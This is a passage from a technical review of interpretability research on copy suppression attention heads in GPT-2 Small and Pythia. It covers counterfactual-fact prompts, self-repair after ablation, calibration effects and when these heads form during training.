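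The paper's central claim is that "at least" 76.9% of the head's role is copy suppression. The figure could be a minimum because CSPA deletes some behavior that most people would call copy suppression, such as lowering "prison" after attending to "prisons". However, the scores of other heads suggest that almost any head would get some credit under this method, which would make the figure too high. Without better controls, one can't tell which error is larger. The missing 23.1% could consist of related word forms, suppression of tokens outside the top 5%, or something unrelated to copying, so it isn't evidence of a second function.

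One of the researchers behind causal scrubbing had similar doubts about its scores. A few months after the original article, this researcher commented that it had been a substantial mistake to believe they knew how to interpret the percentages. A score of 20% or 50% could mean that an explanation was basically wrong, or that it was mostly right but lacked several minor factors. A score of 95% would have been easier to accept. The researcher proposed using such scores to search for explanations, but judging those explanations by whether they help with a separate task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

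## Testing the description on new tasks and prompts

McDougall and colleagues developed the idea of copy suppression on web text and used the same kind of text to score it with CSPA. A harder test is to use the description to predict how the head will behave on a different kind of input, then check the prediction.

### What a held-out test can vary

Held-out inputs can differ from the original ones in several ways, each of which can expose a different mistake:

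| What changes | Example | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | New names in the IOI sentences | The head responds only to certain words |
| Template | A question in place of a repeated sentence | The head responds to a grammatical pattern |
| Task | Random tokens in place of names | The description includes details of one task |
| Strength of the intervention | Multiplying the head's attention by 2, 5 or 10 | The effect comes from disrupting the model, not from the head's function |

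*Copying Before Suppression* strictly separates its held-out prompts from those used to choose the heads. It studies Pythia models, an openly released family with copies saved throughout training. Early in training, these models wrongly prefer the repeated name in IOI sentences. The researchers looked for heads responsible for this preference on one set of prompts, ranked them on a second set and then fixed the selection. They split the remaining names and templates into two non-overlapping groups, using one to compute the heads' average outputs and the other to measure the effect of mean ablation. The ablation improved the logit difference in all four models tested, by 0.18 to 0.80.

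This result could still mean either that the heads copy whichever name they read or that they favour the repeated name for some other reason. To find out which, the researchers replaced the heads' value vectors at the first mention of the repeated name with those for the other name in the sentence, and changed nothing else. Heads that copy should then support the other name, while the second description gives no reason to expect a change. In all four models, the heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name. The right answer gained between 0.21 and 0.97 logits relative to whichever competitor was stronger, the repeated name or a name that did not appear in the prompt.

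The second experiment was more informative because the two descriptions predicted different results. Testing thousands of new prompts doesn't help choose between descriptions that predict the same result. The test is strongest when the descriptions predict changes in opposite directions, because even a rough measurement can then tell them apart.

### Anti-induction on random tokens

In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues noticed a few heads that attend like induction heads but have negative copying scores. They called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and listed them among the findings they couldn't explain. McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads. After "Barack Obama … Barack", such a head attends to "Obama" and makes the model less likely to predict it next.

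A negative copying score doesn't by itself show that a head lowers any logit. The calculation discards negative values, so a head that raised other tokens' logits without changing the attended token's logit would also get the lowest possible score, −1. Identifying suppression requires measuring the head's effect on the attended token's logit.

Repeated sequences of random tokens can test the copy suppression description. When a sequence repeats, induction heads predict the token that came next the first time. That token is already in the text, so a copy suppression head in a later layer should attend back to it and lower its logit. The head would look like an anti-induction head even if it could not detect repeated sequences. The test is demanding because random tokens look nothing like the web text the description was based on and contain no names or grammar for the head to use.

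McDougall and colleagues tested this on heads from GPT, Pythia and SoLU models, the last of which use a different activation function in their MLPs. They scored each head on how much it directly lowered the logit of the correct name in the IOI task, and on how much it directly lowered the logit of the correct next token in a repeated random sequence. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated.

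The correlation has two weaknesses. Both scores are in logits, so a head with large outputs will tend to score high on both if it suppresses anything. The correlation also covers only heads where both scores are positive, which leaves out any head that suppresses in only one setting. In an appendix, McDougall and colleagues compared anti-induction with suppression on ordinary text, using positions where the model's top prediction already appeared in the text. No head suppressed in one setting and promoted in the other, but some suppressed in only one. Copy suppression may therefore explain many anti-induction heads, but probably not all.

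A head could also find the repeated sequence itself, as an induction head does, and the correlation alone is consistent with both mechanisms. Ablating the induction heads would separate them. A copy suppression head should then stop suppressing the repeated token, because nothing earlier in the model predicts it, while a head that does its own matching should continue.

The result is still a good reason to distrust task-specific labels. "Negative name mover" and "anti-induction head" each correctly describe some heads on the data that led to the label, but a reader couldn't predict either behavior from the label for the other. Someone who studied L10H7 only on the IOI task might conclude that it uses information about names and grammatical roles, but McDougall and colleagues argue that both behaviors follow from one general rule that uses neither.

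### False statements in the prompt

Anti-induction and the IOI task are both artificial, and neither involves knowledge about the world. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. They took 10,000 facts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true statements with plausible false ones, and built prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall the true answer, "Apple", or copy the false one, "Google". GPT-2 Small preferred the false answer in 96% of cases.

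To find the heads responsible, they subtracted each head's contribution to the true answer's logit from its contribution to the false answer's. Four heads stood out for favouring the false answer: L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10. The first three are the name movers from the IOI task. L10H7 supplied 33% of the network's total push against the false answer, and L11H10 supplied 37%.

As copy suppression predicts, the name movers copy "Google", and the two negative heads attend back to "Google" and lower its logit. On average, L10H7 lowered the false answer's logit by 1.13 and L11H10 by 1.05, more than any other head in the model. They did not raise the true answer's logit. When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

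They then strengthened the heads by multiplying a single attention weight in each:

$$A_{ij} \leftarrow \alpha\, A_{ij}$$

Here $i$ is the last position and $j$ is the position of the false answer. They made the change after the softmax, so the other weights stayed the same and the weights no longer had to sum to 1. The change multiplies whatever the head writes from position $j$ by $\alpha$. They tried $\alpha$ values of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and chose 5 because it gave the most true answers. This raised the share of true answers from 4% to about 50%, although it altered only two of the model's roughly 33,000 attention weights on each prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

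Ortu and colleagues don't mention using a separate set of prompts to choose $\alpha$. This is unlikely to matter much, because picking the best of only four values on 10,000 prompts is unlikely to produce a good result by chance. A bigger problem is that the word available for copying was false in every prompt.

### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

These results fit two descriptions of the heads, because the copied word in this dataset is always false. The heads may suppress answers that the model represents as false, or they may suppress any copied word. Ortu and colleagues interpret the heads as suppressing false information, but they also cite the work on copy suppression as consistent with their findings, so they don't clearly commit to either description.

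*Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* sets the two descriptions against each other by putting the true answer in the prompt: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". The descriptions now predict different results:

| Effect of strengthening the heads | False answer in the prompt | True answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| If they suppress falsehoods | More true answers | Little change |
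| If they suppress any copying | More true answers | Fewer true answers |
| Observed | More true answers | Fewer true answers |

These heads don't suppress only falsehoods, because the share of true answers fell steadily as the heads grew stronger. In GPT-2 Small, the share was below 90% at strength 5 and below 70% at strength 10. In Pythia-6.9B, it was also below 70% at strength 10, and most of the other answers were "the" or "also".

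The effect was smaller than with false answers. Copy suppression predicts a difference like this, so the result doesn't require the heads to be even partly sensitive to truth. When the prompt contains "Google", the model can recall "Apple" as a strong alternative. When the prompt contains "Apple", copying and recall support the same word, so even if the heads suppress the copying, "Apple" still has support from recall and no obvious competitor.

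The experiment doesn't rule out that the heads suppress all copies but suppress false ones more. One way to test this is to compare how much the heads attend to true and false words that the model predicts equally strongly. Any sensitivity to truth would probably have to come from attention, since the OV circuit of L10H7 lowers the logit of nearly any word the head attends to.

### How the effect depends on strength

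The same study reproduced the original experiment and counted the true answers at six strengths:

| Strength ($\alpha$) | True answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

The counts at 0 and 1 match the 0.65% and 4.13% of Ortu and colleagues almost exactly. Between 0 and 5, each increase in strength produces many more true answers, as it should if the heads hold back the false answer. A simple model shows what the curve measures. Let $m$ be the false answer's lead over the true one in logits, and let $s$ be the amount the two heads together normally subtract from the false answer. If nothing else changes, the lead at strength $\alpha$ is

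$$m - (\alpha - 1)\,s$$

The true answer overtakes the false one when $m$ is less than $(\alpha - 1)s$. The two average effects sum to about 2.2. If $s$ has that value, strength 2 overcomes a lead of 2.2 logits, strength 5 a lead of 8.7 and strength 10 a lead of 20. The curve therefore shows roughly how many prompts have leads of each size. This is an approximation because layer normalisation rescales the outputs and L11H10 has less to suppress once L10H7 is stronger.

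On this model, the true answer should beat the false one more often as the strength increases. But going from 5 to 10 adds only 242 true answers, and at 100 there are almost none. The true answer can beat the false one and still lose to a third word. At high strengths, the heads' outputs are also much larger than any that occurred during the language model's training, so the predictions may break down.

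As a control for this, the researchers strengthened four random selections of heads from the same layers as L10H7 and L11H10. Up to strength 10, the model mostly kept giving the false answer. Above 10, it sometimes gave answers that were neither true nor false. The rise in true answers is therefore specific to the two negative heads, but the collapse at 100 could happen with other heads too.

The control is weaker than it looks, though, because the intervention multiplies a head's existing attention to the false answer, and a randomly chosen head may have almost none. Multiplying an attention weight of 0.001 by 10 changes very little. A stronger control would use heads that attend to the false answer as much as L10H7 does but write something else.

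Copy suppression doesn't specify $s$ or the size of the false answer's lead, so these counts test the direction of the effect on new inputs but not its size.

### When the subject contains the answer

In many CounterFact prompts, the subject contains the true answer. For example, "Honda Aviator" contains the name of the company that makes it. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* reports that this is true of 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. It also reports that at strength 10, GPT-2 Small gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts, but in only 23% of the others.

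Much of the rise in "factual" answers may therefore be a switch from copying one word to copying another. The intervention increases the heads' attention only to the false answer, so any suppression of "Honda" stays at its normal strength. With the false answer suppressed, the model can copy "Honda" from the subject without recalling anything about the product.

On prompts whose subject didn't give away the answer, GPT-2 Small gave neither the true nor the false answer 45% of the time, about twice as often as it gave the true one. The strengthened heads were therefore better at removing the false answer than at producing the true one. Pythia-6.9B showed a smaller gap between the two groups of prompts, probably because it has stored more facts. Strengthening its heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to 40% on the same kind of prompt.

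In a second replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found another problem with the dataset. They checked the claim that each model could complete every statement correctly without the false sentence. Pythia-6.9B's top prediction was right for 9,137 of its 10,000 prompts, but GPT-2 Small's was right for only 5,179.

This number is close to the peak of 5,274 true answers at strength 10. The replication gives a reason to doubt that strengthening the heads restores every answer the model has learned and that the remaining errors come from missing knowledge. Dotsinski and colleagues built a new set of 6,098 prompts where GPT-2 Small had learned the answer and where, after the false sentence, it gave either the true or the false answer. At strength 5, the model gave 2,722 true answers and 3,177 false ones, so missing knowledge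 can't be the main cause of errors at that strength.

### Changes in wording

In the original prompts, the second sentence repeats the first word for word. This strongly encourages induction, and it also leaves open whether the heads respond to one particular sentence pattern. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* combines three patterns in all nine possible ways. One is the plain statement, one has the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google", and one begins with "Many people know". Each cell in the next table gives the number of true answers out of 10,000 at normal strength and at the best strength tested, with the best strength in brackets:

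| First sentence | Second: plain | Second: "Consider" | Second: "Many people know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 412 → 5,274 (10) | 603 → 6,175 (5) | 749 → 6,066 (5) |
| "Consider" | 2,186 → 7,651 (5) | 45 → 4,481 (10) | 259 → 5,636 (5) |
| "Many people know" | 1,928 → 6,988 (5) | 761 → 6,126 (5) | 10 → 3,297 (10) |

Strengthening the heads produced many more true answers in all nine cases. All six mixed pairs peaked at strength 5. When the two sentences had the same pattern, the model began with fewer true answers and reached a lower peak, at strength 10. Copy suppression could explain this difference. Induction heads have more to match when the sentences share a pattern, so the false answer starts with a larger lead, and overcoming it takes more suppression. The researchers suggested this explanation after seeing the results. They also tested no strengths between 5 and 10, so the actual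 peaks may be at other strengths.

They also replaced "Redefine" with nine other openings, including "Repeat" and "Pretend the following is true". In GPT-2 Small, the important heads still favoured the same answers, although the size of their effect varied a little.

Dotsinski and colleagues tried five openings of their own and also turned the second sentence into a question, as in "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". They call strengthening the heads "ablation", which normally means the opposite. In the table, the percentages leave out answers that were neither true nor false. The last column is calculated from their counts and shows how many times higher the odds of a true answer over a false one were at strength 5:

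| Prompt | True answers, normal strength | True answers, strength 5 | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.2% | 16 times |
| "Assess" | 6.4% | 49.1% | 14 times |
| "Fact Check" | 3.4% | 32.1% | 13 times |
| "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% | 23 times |
| "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% | 15 times |
| "Verify" | 4.3% | 42.7% | 17 times |
| "Redefine", with a question | 49.8% | 94.0% | 16 times |

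Strengthening the heads multiplied the odds of a true answer by between 13 and 23 for all six openings, so its effect seems to depend less on the opening word than Dotsinski and colleagues conclude. The percentages of true answers at strength 5 range from 31% to 50%, but the openings also started from different levels. The odds increased by the largest factor for "Review", which ended with the lowest percentage. This is roughly what we would expect if the heads subtract a similar amount from the false answer's logit whatever the opening, and the opening mainly affects how strongly the model copies in the first place.

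The question format raised the share of true answers to about half without any change to the heads, so rewording the prompt worked about as well as strengthening the heads did with the original wording. Both changes together gave 94.0%, but that figure excludes about 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts, for which the model gave neither answer. True answers made up only 64% of the total.

Strengthening the heads reduced the number of false answers from 2,171 to 175, but increased the number of true answers only from 2,158 to 2,751. The other 1,403 lost false answers were replaced, on net, by other words. A head that promotes facts should have turned more of the false answers into true ones, since the model could answer all of these questions correctly without the false sentence. A head that suppresses copies would lower the false answer without favoring the true one over other words.

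### Variation by subject area

Both replications found that the effect depends on what the prompt is about. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* sorts prompts by type of subject and type of answer, such as a place, a language or an organisation. Changing the type of answer affected the heads' contributions much more than changing the type of subject, although this comparison used groups of only 124 prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the most influential heads varied in strength but favoured the same side in every category.

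Some heads in Pythia-6.9B favoured the true answer on some prompts and the false answer on others. L24H5, for example, favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. Its average contribution over the whole dataset was close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it. The researchers suggest that heads become more specialised as models grow, but they compared only two models, from different families.

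Dotsinski and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort the GPT-2 prompts into 26 subject areas. More than half of the prompts fell into two areas, "Autos and Vehicles" and "Computers and Electronics". Strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 made true answers outnumber false ones in those two areas and in "Internet and Telecom", but false answers still outnumbered true ones in all the other areas. They conclude that which heads matter depends on the subject area.

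A simpler explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that some prompts contain a clue to the true answer. Nearly all the prompts about cars and computers ask which company makes a product, and the product's name usually begins with the company's. Prompts about the arts tend to ask about a celebrity's citizenship or a film's original language, where the subject contains no such clue. The heads may suppress the false answer equally well in both areas, but the true answer may benefit more when the model can copy it from the subject. Comparing prompts with and without clues in the same area would help to separate the two explanations, and so would measuring the drop in the false answer's logit instead of counting true answers.

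They also tried MQuAKE, a dataset with more questions about the arts, sport and government, but only 228 prompts met their criteria. In the computer category, strengthening the heads changed the answers from 2 true and 7 false to 8 true and 1 false. It made little difference in most other categories, and the number of false answers rose for prompts about people and society. With so few prompts, these results could easily change in a larger sample.

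The effect was also much smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from Meta. Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened the two heads that most favoured the true answer, and separately switched off the head that most favoured the false one. Both changes raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The researchers suggest that the work may be spread over more heads in this model, or that the logit lens fails to identify the right ones. Either way, the experiment is a poor test of copy suppression in Llama, because a head can favour the true answer by raising that answer's logit without suppressing any copied word.

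## Self-repair, calibration and how suppression heads form

Copy suppression also makes a prediction about the rest of the model. L10H7 lowers a word only if earlier components are predicting it, so if one removes the components that copy the word, the head should have nothing left to suppress. Part of the damage from the removal would then undo itself. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two changes that follow when they ablate a head:

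$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Self-repair is the change in the logit of the correct next token minus the change in the ablated head's own direct effect on that logit. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

### Removing the name movers

McDougall and colleagues tested the prediction on the IOI task by ablating the name movers, which copy the right name. For each later component $c$, they measured its direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, $x_c$, and after it, $y_c$. The component's share of the self-repair is its own change divided by the total change:

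$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

An example with invented numbers shows how a head can repair the model without ever helping it:

| Component | Before | After | Change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression head | −1.5 | −0.7 | +0.8 | 40% |
| Backup head | 0.1 | 1.1 | +1.0 | 50% |
| Another head | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −10% |
| MLP | −0.2 | 0.2 | +0.4 | 20% |

The suppression head still suppresses the right answer after the ablation, but less than before. Shares can be negative, so the positive ones can add up to more than 100%.

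L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39% of the self-repair. It isn't entirely clear which heads were removed to get this figure. According to the paper's text, the experiment removes all three name movers, but the plot's caption lists only those in layer 9, and the plot includes L10H0, the third name mover, among the later heads that respond.

To check that the 39% comes from copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to the two negative heads with the name movers' output on sentences with unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to both names, with an average gap in attention of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. This shows that they rely on the name movers' output to attend more to the right name, as copy suppression predicts. But a suppression head that attends equally to both names should suppress them about equally, so L10H7's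 change of sign remains unexplained.

The figure is similar in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the ten heads that most promoted the right name, then tested the model on 2,000 prompts they had not used to choose the heads. The rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 logits of this, about a third, and other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51. Nearly all of the remainder came from the final layer normalisation.

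They also point out that this kind of repair is limited, because GPT-2 XL's suppression heads normally subtract 0.41 logits from the right answer's lead and can restore only about that much by stopping. As Gupta and colleagues ablated more heads, the other components accounted for a growing share of the repair. The 39% in GPT-2 Small is therefore specific to one task and one ablation.

### Backup heads

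Some of the other heads that respond barely affect the answer in the intact model, but start promoting the right name once the name movers are gone. These are the backup heads. They respond to the name movers in the opposite way from the negative heads:

| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| When name movers copy a name | Attend to it more | Attend to it less |
| When they attend to a name | Lower its logit | Raise its logit |
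| When the name movers are gone | Suppress less | Copy more |

McDougall and colleagues found the first row of this pattern in the weights. They passed each of 141 names through a name mover's OV circuit, used the result as a later head's query, and ranked all 141 names by attention score. A median rank of 1 for the copied name means the head typically attends to that name most, and a median rank near 141 means it typically attends to it least. L10H7 and L11H10 had a median rank of 1 with both name movers in layer 9. Three of the backup heads, L10H2, L10H10 and L11H2, had median ranks between 136 and 141.

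The signal that holds back the backup heads does not seem to be the predicted word's unembedding direction. Removing that signal should switch the backup heads on, but when McDougall and colleagues removed this direction from the later heads' input, most backup heads hardly changed. Adding more of the direction didn't reliably reduce their attention to the name either, although adding more of L9H9's whole output did. We therefore can't use the logit lens to predict when a backup head will act, although we can at least partly do so for L10H7.

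"Backup" is another label that depends on the task. Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. In the IOI task, they also start copying names if they receive the input that the name movers normally read. Possibly, several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it also signals that it is done. Rushing and Nanda connect this to the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream contains a guess about the next token and each layer refines it. They call the hypothesis speculative and note that induction heads, for example, don't seem to have backups.

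### L11H10 and L10H7

One suppression head can also compensate for the loss of another. As the path experiment showed, L11H10 suppresses a copied word more when L10H7 hasn't already done so. Suppose L10H7 subtracts 0.7 from the logit of "love", and without it L11H10 subtracts an extra 0.3. Ablating L10H7 then raises the logit by only 0.4. The self-repair is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, which is negative because the repair lowers the logit. The change in the output therefore understates how much L10H7 normally suppresses "love". This effect also complicates experiments on other heads, so McDougall and colleagues ablated L10H7 along with the name movers in some of their work on backup heads.

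### What self-repair does to importance scores

Researchers often rank a model's heads by ablating each one and measuring how much worse the model gets. Self-repair can make an important head look unimportant by this measure. In the IOI task, for example, ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same problem outside the IOI task. They replaced the output of each head in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text (resample ablation), testing on a million tokens of the model's training data. For many heads, this lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect, and they found the same in other model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

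Some of this repair involves no response from any component. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, and the final layer normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges all the remaining logits. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, removing a head that affects only the final residual stream changes the logit by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

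Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21 because the 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer normalisation makes up for around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect, on the tokens where that effect is largest. They treat the figure as a rough guide, partly because they had to cap extreme values. Elsewhere they describe it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The type of ablation also affects how often the layer normalisation divisor shrinks. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

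They also found individual MLP neurons that work much like suppression heads. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

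Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They argue that an ablation doesn't switch anything on, and that the later component was already responding to the removed signal in the intact model. To test this, they varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1 the signal has its normal value, at 0 it favours neither answer, and at −1 it has the value from a prompt with the opposite answer. They propose that a later component $r$ contributes

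$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component helps more as the signal weakens. In four models that judged statements true or false, lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at held-out doses fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, and all seven had negative slopes.

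The equation could describe both kinds of repairing head. To use invented numbers, a suppression head might have $\text{own} = 0$ and $\gamma = -1$, so it contributes −1 normally and 0 without the signal. A backup head might have $\text{own} = 1$ and the same slope, so it contributes 0 normally and 1 without the signal. The results are still compatible with the claim that self-repair is noisy. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over prompts from narrow tasks, while Rushing and Nanda found the noise in individual tokens of general text. A component could follow a straight line on average and still be hard to predict on any one sentence.

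Self-repair is less of a problem when the goal is only to identify which heads belong to a circuit. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out if their scores fall by half. Self-repair is a bigger problem for claims about the size of an effect, and for heads near the cut-off. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the layer normalisation divisor fixed, ablating only selected paths, or avoiding zero ablation. CSPA ablates only selected paths, so L11H10 cannot compensate for L10H7.

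Ablation scores can also be wrong because of a coding error. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a natural way to write the code that deletes part of the attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads together, so the deleted part doesn't correspond to a single head. On a copying task, the resulting scores had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two lists of the top five heads did not overlap.

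### Entropy and calibration

Wang and colleagues guessed that negative heads help the model to hedge. McDougall and colleagues looked for this on ordinary text in two ways. The first was entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens and high when it spreads the probability widely:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

They compared the entropy of the final predictions with and without each head's direct effect. Most heads lower the entropy, but L10H7 raises it and stands out more than any other head. L11H10 and L8H10 also raise it noticeably.

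We should expect this from any head that suppresses likely words, whatever the reason. If a head lowers the logit of token $t$ by a small amount $\delta$, the entropy changes by about

$$\delta\,p_t\,(\log p_t + H)$$

This is positive whenever $p_t$ is greater than $e^{-H}$. GPT-2 Small's average loss is about 3.03, and if its entropy is typically similar, the threshold is about 5%. Lowering the probability of almost any likely word would therefore raise the entropy, so the result doesn't show that L10H7's function is to make the model less certain.

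The second measure was calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the tokens it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time, and overconfident if they are correct less often. McDougall and colleagues compared GPT-2 Small's calibration curve with that of a model that is always certain, and summarized the comparison as a score that is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for complete overconfidence. The score can also be 0 when overconfidence at some probabilities cancels underconfidence at others. By this measure, L10H7 reduces overconfidence and most other heads increase it.

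They add that removing L10H7's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident overall. This contradicts their other results. If the head reduces overconfidence, removing it should make the model more overconfident, which the entropy result also suggests. They may have reversed the direction in reporting this switch. The effect does seem large compared with the model's total miscalibration, but the claimed switch is not reliable as it stands.

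### Three theories of why suppression heads form

McDougall and colleagues set out to explain what L10H7 does. They also offer theories of why training produced it, but call them speculative. The first, the hedging theory, is that suppression heads form to reduce overconfidence. The calibration results fit this theory, but they would also fit a head that formed for another reason and improved calibration as a side effect. A better test would be to check, just as the head is forming, whether it helps most where the model is almost certain of a wrong word.

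The second theory is that early layers learn to copy words from the text, and suppression heads then form to correct mistakes like "love and love". If so, suppression should form around the time that other heads start to copy, or soon after.

The third theory is that the heads form to cancel a side effect of GPT-2 Small's shared embedding and unembedding matrix, which pushes the model to predict that each token will immediately repeat. McDougall and colleagues found their strongest examples in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's versions of GPT-2, which all share the matrix. But they also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which have separate matrices, so sharing a matrix may make suppression stronger but can't be the only cause. If the heads first form to cancel this side effect, they should attend mostly to the current token early in training.

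Suppression heads can form without dropout, since the Pythia models have them and were trained without it. This counts against the idea that self-repair comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could teach it to compensate for missing parts.

The function words that L10H7 fails to suppress don't help to choose between the three theories, since each theory explains why words like "of" would need less suppression. A head's original purpose may also differ from its main use in the finished model. For example, L10H7 may have learned to suppress related forms such as "prison" and "prisons" long after it formed.

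*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* reports that copy suppression heads and name movers each emerge at similar points in training across Pythia models of different sizes. This fits with the heads developing in a regular order, but it doesn't show that one kind causes the other to form.

Gupta and colleagues followed four Pythia models through training and measured how strongly the suppression heads pushed against the right answer on the IOI task. They compared this with the overshoot, the amount by which the right answer's lead in the middle layers exceeded its final lead. The two broadly rose and fell together, as one would expect if suppression develops to correct the overshoot. However, suppression in the late layers increases the overshoot by reducing the final lead, so some of the correlation is built into the measurements. Gupta and colleagues also note that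 they only observed the models and didn't intervene in their training.

### Copying and suppression in Pythia's training

*Copying Before Suppression*, by Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin, gives the most detailed evidence about the order. Early in training, Pythia models wrongly rank the repeated name above the correct one in the IOI task. During this phase, Pythia-160M's accuracy in choosing between the two names fell to 32%, below the 50% expected by chance, while its loss on ordinary text kept improving. The same dip occurred in nine other training runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights. At the lowest point, the model's top prediction was usually neither name, so the dip reflects how the model ranks the two names, not which word it would write.

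Dahiya and Blondin used separate prompts to select, validate and evaluate the copying heads behind part of this preference. A head passed selection if replacing it made the right name more likely and increased that name's lead over its competitors. In Pythia-160M, 21 of 144 heads passed. For the evaluation, they computed the heads' average outputs on 64 pairs of names and measured the effect of substituting those averages on 192 other pairs.

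They also compared the chosen heads with 200 other sets of heads from the same layers that had similar attention and outputs. On the prompts for this comparison, replacing the chosen heads in Pythia-160M improved the logit difference by 1.09, while replacing the other sets changed it by between −0.02 and +0.06. The gap was much smaller in a separately trained copy of the model, where the chosen heads scored 0.319 and the best of the other sets scored 0.316. The main evaluation used only three or four groups of templates per model, so it gives better evidence about new names than about new wording.

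Dahiya and Blondin then took each finished model and found the head that did most to keep it from choosing the repeated name. They followed the same head back to the point where accuracy was lowest:

| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the repeated name's second mention, at the lowest point | 0.9% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| The same, at the end of training | 93.4% | 33.6% | 52.7% |
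| Logit difference at the lowest point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| With the finished head transplanted | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
| At the end of training | +3.79 | +3.09 | +3.23 |
| Share of the improvement recovered | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

In Pythia-160M, the head gave less than 1% of its attention to the repeated name when the model's accuracy was lowest. A thousand training steps later, as accuracy recovered, it gave 85%. Attention to the repeated name also increased greatly in the other two models, but it didn't start below 1%.

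Dahiya and Blondin transplanted only the finished head's query, key, value and output weights into the early model. This one head recovered between 35% and 68% of the total improvement, while transplanting eight randomly chosen heads recovered at most 11%. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 left Pythia-160M below chance, so the early head was not simply a weaker version of the finished one. The early model must already have contained much of the information the finished head needs, because the head worked without any other changes.

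Unlike the copying heads, the suppressing head was chosen because it had the largest effect of any head in the finished model. Its effect there may therefore look larger than it would on new prompts. The transplant is better evidence because it measures the head's effect in a different model, which was not used to choose the head.

Harmful copying appeared before suppression, which supports but doesn't establish the theory that suppression corrects naive copying. Dahiya and Blondin say that suppression may become useful only once copying exists, but that the training data might produce the same order for some other reason. To find out, one would have to speed up or delay copying during training and see whether suppression also appeared earlier or later.

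It's also unclear whether these heads do the same thing as L10H7. The Pythia heads lower the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, while L10H7 lowers the right one. A copy suppression head should attend to whichever name the model is predicting. By the end of training, Pythia-160M strongly favours the right name, yet the suppressing head still gives 93% of its attention to the wrong one. This could be copy suppression if earlier layers favour the repeated name, but the head could also be detecting repetition directly. Strengthening the prediction of the right name in the head's query would help distinguish these possibilities, because a copy suppression head should then shift its attention to that name.

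## Suppression heads in larger models and other tasks

Nearly all the detailed evidence for copy suppression comes from L10H7, one head in a model with 124 million parameters. McDougall and colleagues also looked for similar heads in other models, but they ran fewer tests on the larger ones.

### GPT-2 Medium and Pythia

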